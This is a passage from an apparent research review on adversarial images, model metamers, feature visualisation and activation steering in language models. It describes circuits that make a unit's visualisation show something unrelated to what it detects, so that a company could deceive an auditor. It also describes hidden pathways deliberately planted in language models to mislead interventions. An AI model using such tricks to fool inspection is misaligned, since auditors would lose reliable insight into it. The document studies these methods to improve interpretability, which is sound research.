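Crawford and colleagues tested how many adversarial images depend on features of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. If a change to a photograph fools the original network but barely affects the copies, it probably exploits a quirk of that one network. Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs.

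They divided the shift in the copies' output by the usual difference between real photographs of the two classes. When each colour value could change by at most 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, the shift was below a tenth of the usual difference for 39.6% of the successful attacks, compared with 0.2% when the limit was 8. Small changes often exploit quirks, while larger ones mostly use features that the copies share.

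Two further experiments support this distinction. In the first, the researchers repeated the mislabelling experiment with attacks designed not to affect the copies. The new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, so these attacks contained almost nothing that applies to real photographs. In the second, the researchers applied the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to both kinds of attack. Ordinary attacks kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the attacks designed not to affect the copies went back to the correct label.

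All these experiments made small changes to photographs, so they do not directly explain images optimised from noise. Fooling images also seem to combine evidence that several networks use with evidence peculiar to one network. In the 2014 experiments, two networks agreed on the labels of ImageNet fooling images much more often when they differed only in their starting weights than when they had different architectures.

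### Images that a network treats as the same

A network that recognises cats has to ignore many differences between photographs of cats, but it may also ignore differences that matter to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences using model metamers, which are physically different inputs that produce almost the same activity at some stage of a network.

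To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activity at one stage for a photograph. Starting from noise, they changed the pixels until the activity at that stage matched. Every later stage matched too, including the final classification. They kept an image only if its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than the activity of random pairs of photographs matched, and if the network gave it the same class as the original.

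Activation maximisation often produces images that excite a unit far more than any photograph does. Metamers avoid this weakness because each one produces the activity of an ordinary photograph. From the matched stage onwards, the network can barely distinguish the metamer from that photograph.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. The researchers tested five standard image networks with 22 people, and five networks trained on larger datasets with 21 people. Metamers from early stages usually resembled the original photograph, and people recognised them. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the original photographs.

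The same happened with speech when twenty people listened to metamers from two speech-recognition networks and chose the word they heard from a list of 793. They recognised far fewer words in metamers from the late stages, and many of these metamers sounded like noise. Training image networks without labels, or on images that discourage reliance on texture, did not solve the problem.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but still harder than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not. Among adversarially trained networks, however, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31, p = 0.099). Penalising rough textures during the search also made metamers easier to recognise, but less than adversarial training did. Feather and colleagues left such penalties out of their main experiments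 because a natural-looking result would hide the difference they wanted to measure.

Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 too. Across many networks and stages, people mostly recognised the same metamers that other networks did. The invariances therefore seem to be largely specific to individual networks rather than a general consequence of learning to classify photographs. This is compatible with the shared features that Ilyas and colleagues found. A small change to a photograph can add evidence that many networks use, while an image optimised from noise against one network can leave out evidence that the others use.

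People might also have individual invariances, but nobody can optimise an image against the activity of a whole human visual system. *MAME*, a 2026 method, instead uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for metamers. Feather and colleagues doubt that individual invariances are unavoidable, because changes to models' training and architecture reduced them.

The search results show that the network treats some meaningless images as equivalent to photographs. These images may not be typical metamers, though, because a search may find some kinds more easily than others.

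### Visualisations that do not match behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to how it responds to photographs. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. It combines a feather unit F, a doughnut unit D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that occur during a search. In effect, the new unit computes

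A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. Suppose that D is 3, F is 5 and k is 100. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A is 5, the feather unit's value. During a search, the second term is zero and A is 3, the doughnut unit's value, so the search increases the doughnut response.

The researchers put such a circuit on every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier. This let them give each class another class's visualisation, or replace the visualisations with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

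A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that are inactive for every training image and respond only to the much stronger activity that visualisations usually produce. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use such methods to deceive an auditor, but they are not evidence that ordinary networks have the same problem.

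Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that visualisations and photographs produced in each layer of an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should excite many of the same units as photographs of cats. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore reached the right output for the visualisations largely through different processing than it used for photographs.

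This is the most direct evidence that the search finds something other than ordinary processing. It comes only from last-layer units in one network, using one visualisation method. VITAL would probably do better on this test, because it explicitly matches activity in earlier layers to that of photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what can be inferred from a unit's maximum and minimum. Two units could both give their maximum of 1 for one optimised image and their minimum of 0 for another image, while one responds strongly to most photographs and the other to almost none. For general neural networks, and even for functions known to be piecewise affine, no method that uses only those two images can guarantee better predictions of a unit's response to a new image than always guessing the midpoint. No such method can even be guaranteed to tell whether the response is closer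 to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a visualisation can still suggest a useful hypothesis about a particular network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore, not to confirm hypotheses, and combining them with other evidence, such as photographs that strongly activate the same unit.

### Can people guess the machine's label?

People can often guess how a network labels a fooling image, which suggests that these images contain features people can see. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this with 48 patterned images from the 2014 experiments. They told 200 people that a machine had classified each image and asked them to choose between its label and a random label from the set. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

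Other groups chose between the network's top two labels, or from all 48. One group had to match labels to eight images that looked like television static. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people agreed with the network.

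| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, choose one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The two measures give very different impressions of how well participants agreed with the network. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on only two of 48 images counted as above chance. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. In the experiments, none of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels agreed with it on half of the images. Still, agreement of 10% is about five times what guessing would give, so some images contain visible clues.

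The clues seem to narrow down the possible labels without identifying the right one. Dujmović and colleagues offered people four labels for each of ten of the images. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that shared visible features with the image, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network's label for an image with a glowing orange curve was "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available.

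The low agreement shows that the 74% depended heavily on how easy the wrong answers were to reject. It does not estimate how people would label the images freely, because the researchers used their own judgement to choose tempting alternatives.

Agreement also depended on which images people saw. For the same ten classes, people agreed with the network more often than chance on the images that others had judged most typical of the class and less often than chance on the least typical ones, although the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was exactly at chance for new static-like images made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18.

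Images that fool many networks were no easier for people to match to the networks' label. Dujmović and colleagues collected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the choices included tempting alternative labels, two randomly chosen networks agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%. Networks can therefore share features that people either don't see or don't treat as evidence for the class.

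These features also affect people to some extent. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle changes made to mislead networks also influence people's judgements. In an earlier experiment, which Dujmović and colleagues discuss, altered photographs flashed for about 70 milliseconds lowered human accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

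### Tests that could tell the interpretations apart

No single picture can settle which interpretation is right, but each interpretation leads to different predictions about further tests.

| Test | The image shows a feature in ordinary use | The image shows one network's invariance | The image is a product of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it to separately trained networks | Most respond in the same way | Most do not recognise it | Most do not recognise it |
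| Compare its internal activity with that of photographs | Similar through the middle and late layers | Similar from the matched stage onwards | Similar only near the output, if at all |
| Add or remove the pattern in ordinary photographs | The response rises or falls as predicted | The response stays the same | The response changes little or unpredictably |

The easiest test is whether an optimised output transfers to other networks, but the result can mislead. An output can transfer because networks trained on the same photographs share a misleading shortcut, or may not transfer if it depends on a real feature that the other networks have not learned. Internal activity gives more detail, but similarity in the final layers is weak evidence because the search optimises for it directly.

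Crawford and colleagues used a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Among attacks that changed colours by at most 3, the share that barely affected the copies fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.38 (Euclidean distance), whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. The quirks and the shared features probably have different causes, since the method reduced the quirks without making the shared features more robust.

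Interventions are the most convincing test because they require a prediction about new inputs. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes such a test in people. The researchers used a network that predicts fMRI activity to optimise images for the predicted response of chosen visual regions, then showed the images to people in a scanner. The images reliably drove the targeted regions. Researchers can therefore use images optimised on a model to predict how another system will behave, although this result alone does not show which part of an image caused the response.

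Mirroring images from left to right would be a simple test of the diagonal feature in Stable Diffusion. It turns a diagonal from the top left into one from the top right but leaves the objects and colours unchanged. If the feature responds to the direction that the optimised pictures suggest, its activity should fall when the model processes mirrored versions of the training images that activate it most.

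## Language models whose internal activations are pushed too far

The steering that Szokalski and Modrzejewski used to make starting images is also common in language models, where it is called activation steering. It changes a vector inside the model without changing the prompt, so it does not involve an optimised input.

### Adding a vector to a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector, often of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer adds its own result to this vector, and a final step turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. To steer the model, one replaces the hidden state h at a chosen layer with

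h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. In a common method, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, also use, v is the average hidden state for texts that express a concept minus the average for texts that do not.

The size of the steering addition depends on both α and the length of v, so the ratio ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖ is a more comparable measure than α alone. If v is at right angles to the hidden state h, a ratio of 0.5 turns h by 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer, while a ratio of 5 turns it by 79 degrees and makes it about five times as long. Steering goes too far when the addition is no longer small compared with the usual length of h, although the ratio at which the text gets worse depends on the model, the layer and the concept.

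Language models have no designed prior over their hidden states. The nearest equivalent is the distribution that ordinary text produces, which researchers estimate by running the model on many texts.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector to a model's hidden state almost surely gives a state that no prompt could produce. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so the steered state almost never exactly equals one of their hidden states. This also holds for tiny vectors, so the theorem cannot be used to tell when steering has gone too far.

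Their distance test is more informative. In three small models, they tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one whose hidden state was closest to the steered state. Even the closest was far away, and it usually belonged to the original prompt, however strong the steering. They found this surprising, but it has a simple geometric explanation. The squared distance from the steered state to the state h′ of another prompt is

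‖h − h′‖² + 2α v·(h − h′) + α²‖v‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate. If v is nearly perpendicular to the differences between prompts, the middle term is small and the original prompt stays closest.

### What happens as the strength increases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of how steering strength affects accuracy. It tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, at steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The steering factor is not measured relative to the length of the hidden state, so it is not comparable with the strengths in other studies.

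Side effects appeared even within the moderate range. One feature responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10%, but also its age-bias score by 13%. Steering can therefore change unintended traits even when accuracy on a knowledge test stays normal. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper, found that steering a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning.

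In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question while they varied the strength of the same gender-bias feature. Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and discussed women in elementary teaching, in mostly fluent English.

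Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how token probabilities change with steering strength, α, in a simplified language model. As α increases, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak first. Steering is useful at intermediate values of α, where the concept's tokens have become likely but the probability is not yet concentrated on a few of them.

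They also proved that, for small α, the model's average prediction error grows with α². This follows from their assumption that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly, since any change can then only increase the error. In eleven real models, the error followed the same U-shaped curve around α = 0. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss of ability to hidden states leaving the region that training produced, but it assumes this decline in its model.

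At very large α, the logits approach

LN(v) · Wᵀ

where LN is layer normalisation and W is the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. Because layer normalisation bounds what the later layers can add, αv eventually outweighs everything that came from the prompt. The prediction error then levels off. At α = 200, the most likely tokens included "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "murderous" and "deadly" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics.

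This limit helps explain why strongly steered models fixate and repeat themselves. The steering vector alone determines which words are likely. If the steering is also applied to each new token, the probabilities are almost the same at every step, and the model keeps choosing from the same few words. In some of the experiments, the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated.

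Such output still reflects the training text in its word associations, because the model learned from that text that laughter goes with joy. Real words alone are weak evidence of this, because the vocabulary consists largely of words and pieces of words. A string of related words with no grammar or connection to the prompt does not resemble the writing the model learned from.

### Injected concepts

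*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models could report that someone was steering them. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words by recording the hidden state after the request "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average hidden state for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

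Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one.

The model usually did not report weaker injections, and stronger ones made it fixate on the concept, which Lindsey compares to brain damage. With "dust" injected, it described a faint speck of dust as if one were present. With "vegetables", it answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as if it ate food. At still higher strengths, its text was often garbled.

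The direction of the vector mattered as well as its length. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model reported anything, and then only in 9 of 100 trials. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model say "yes" more often. At strength 2, they did not increase the number of positive answers to unrelated questions.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with large open models. These models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false alarms, and attributed the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

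A model's own report is a poor way to detect excessive steering. In Lindsey's tests, the model failed to notice most injections even at the strength that worked best, and its answers became incoherent at the strengths where a warning would matter most.

### Stable regions

The output does not always change gradually as a hidden state moves. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the hidden states A and B of two prompts after the first layer and moved in a straight line between them:

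A + t(B − A), with t from 0 to 1

They measured how much the hidden state after the last layer changed. For dissimilar prompts, it hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts that differed only in a word such as "breathtaking" or "spectacular", it changed at a nearly steady rate. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions.

The jumps were almost absent in untrained models, and became sharper with more training and in larger models. The main tests covered models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not. A path between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed only one jump, although hundreds or thousands of internal units changed sign along it. Stable regions therefore seem much larger than the affine regions in the ReLU theorem.

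Ordinary hidden states lie on both sides of a stable region's edge, so the edge resembles a decision boundary more than the edge of the natural distribution. Steering can therefore change a model's answer abruptly without pushing its activations outside that distribution.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated hidden states without changing their length and recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold. In six models, this angle was smaller when they rotated towards a concept, such as gender or wealth, than when they rotated towards a mixture of two concepts. They suggest that the network corrects small errors but not meaningful changes.

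The difference is small. For two equally sensitive directions, their formula says that the sine of the angle must be larger for an even mixture by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

where p is 2 if the network treats no direction as special. They measured a p of about 2.3 for concepts, which gives a factor of 1.05. For random directions, p was about 2.

### Keeping steered states near natural ones

One remedy is to change the hidden state's direction without increasing its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) does this by rotating the state within a plane instead of adding a vector to it.

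Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether steering should preserve a hidden state's original length. In seven models, a simple classifier could recognise a concept from the hidden state's direction almost as well as from the full state, but length alone was nearly useless. They then rotated hidden states until the cosine of the angle with the concept's direction was 0.7, and varied only the length. Making the states 20% longer than the originals reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the concept. Since 20% was the largest increase they tried, the best length could be greater.

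Simple geometry suggests why. If a hidden state starts at right angles to the concept, this rotation shrinks everything else in it to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71% of its original size. Making the state 20% longer brings this back to 86%. Ordinary addition reaches the same angle by making the state 40% longer, which leaves the rest unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva found that addition matched to the same angle also preserved fluency better than strict rotation at high strengths. They suspect that strong rotation removes information needed for coherent text. A hidden state can therefore have a natural length and still be unnatural, as Bodin and colleagues found for the starting noise of image generators.

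*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a path through a model's natural hidden states for an ordered concept, such as the days of the week, and steers along it. The outputs resembled unsteered ones more closely than those from straight-line steering did. A straight line between two states can leave the curved region where natural states lie, much as the midpoint of two Gaussian codes falls inside the shell rather than on it.

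Some methods adjust the size of the push instead. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared a fixed addition with two methods that steer towards a target. In steering for compassion at strengths of 4 or more, the fixed addition lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while the targeted methods did not. Steering for honesty had no such effect.

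*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) limits the steered feature to its natural range and penalises repetition. It attributes the improvement in fluency to more natural hidden states. However, a repetition penalty can improve the text without making the hidden states more natural, so the improvement from using both methods does not show that more natural hidden states caused it.

### Whether the results apply to ordinary text

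Researchers also change hidden states to learn how a model works. If a change makes the model choose a plural verb, they may conclude that they have found how the model normally represents plurals. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions of this kind often produce unnatural hidden states. Some departures from natural states are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that ordinary text never uses, so the model can produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a training penalty that keeps changed states closer to natural ones.

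In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily such cases can be detected. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed later activity outside its usual range. By removing the pathways, they could see which successful interventions had depended on them.

Distance from natural hidden states did not identify these cases. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, while guessing would score 0.5. The interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

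Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later layers. It restricts each unit to its range in natural runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of values was unusual.

Optimised interventions were especially likely to exploit the planted pathways, much as searches over images find a classifier's quirks. On the he-or-she task, when the pathways pushed units out of range, they produced most of the effect in 81–100% of the successful interventions.

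In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search on verb agreement, which was not allowed to use the directions that normally carry the information. The test could have missed pathways that keep every unit in range. Success under strong steering is therefore weak evidence about ordinary processing unless smaller changes or tests of later layers support it. Attempts to read features from extreme optimised images have the same problem.

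### The comparison with image generators

Very strong steering exaggerates a language model's output, much as very long codes saturate a DCGAN's colours, by concentrating probability on a few words.

Steering adds a different vector to the hidden state, which can completely overwhelm the prompt's influence. Lengthening an image code keeps its direction, so a closer equivalent would be to multiply a hidden state by ten. Layer normalisation would cancel much of that change, as StyleGAN's rescaling cancels changes in the length of its first code.

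A GAN also produces the whole image from one code in a single pass, whereas a language model generates one token at a time and uses each token as input for the next, so one strange word can lead to others. If steering changes the hidden states of only some tokens, the model can still use the unchanged hidden states of the rest.

Typical hidden states are also harder to identify because hidden states have no designed prior. Researchers can compare the length of an image code with a known distribution, but whether a hidden state is typical depends on the texts used for comparison. A state that is rare in novels may be common in computer code.
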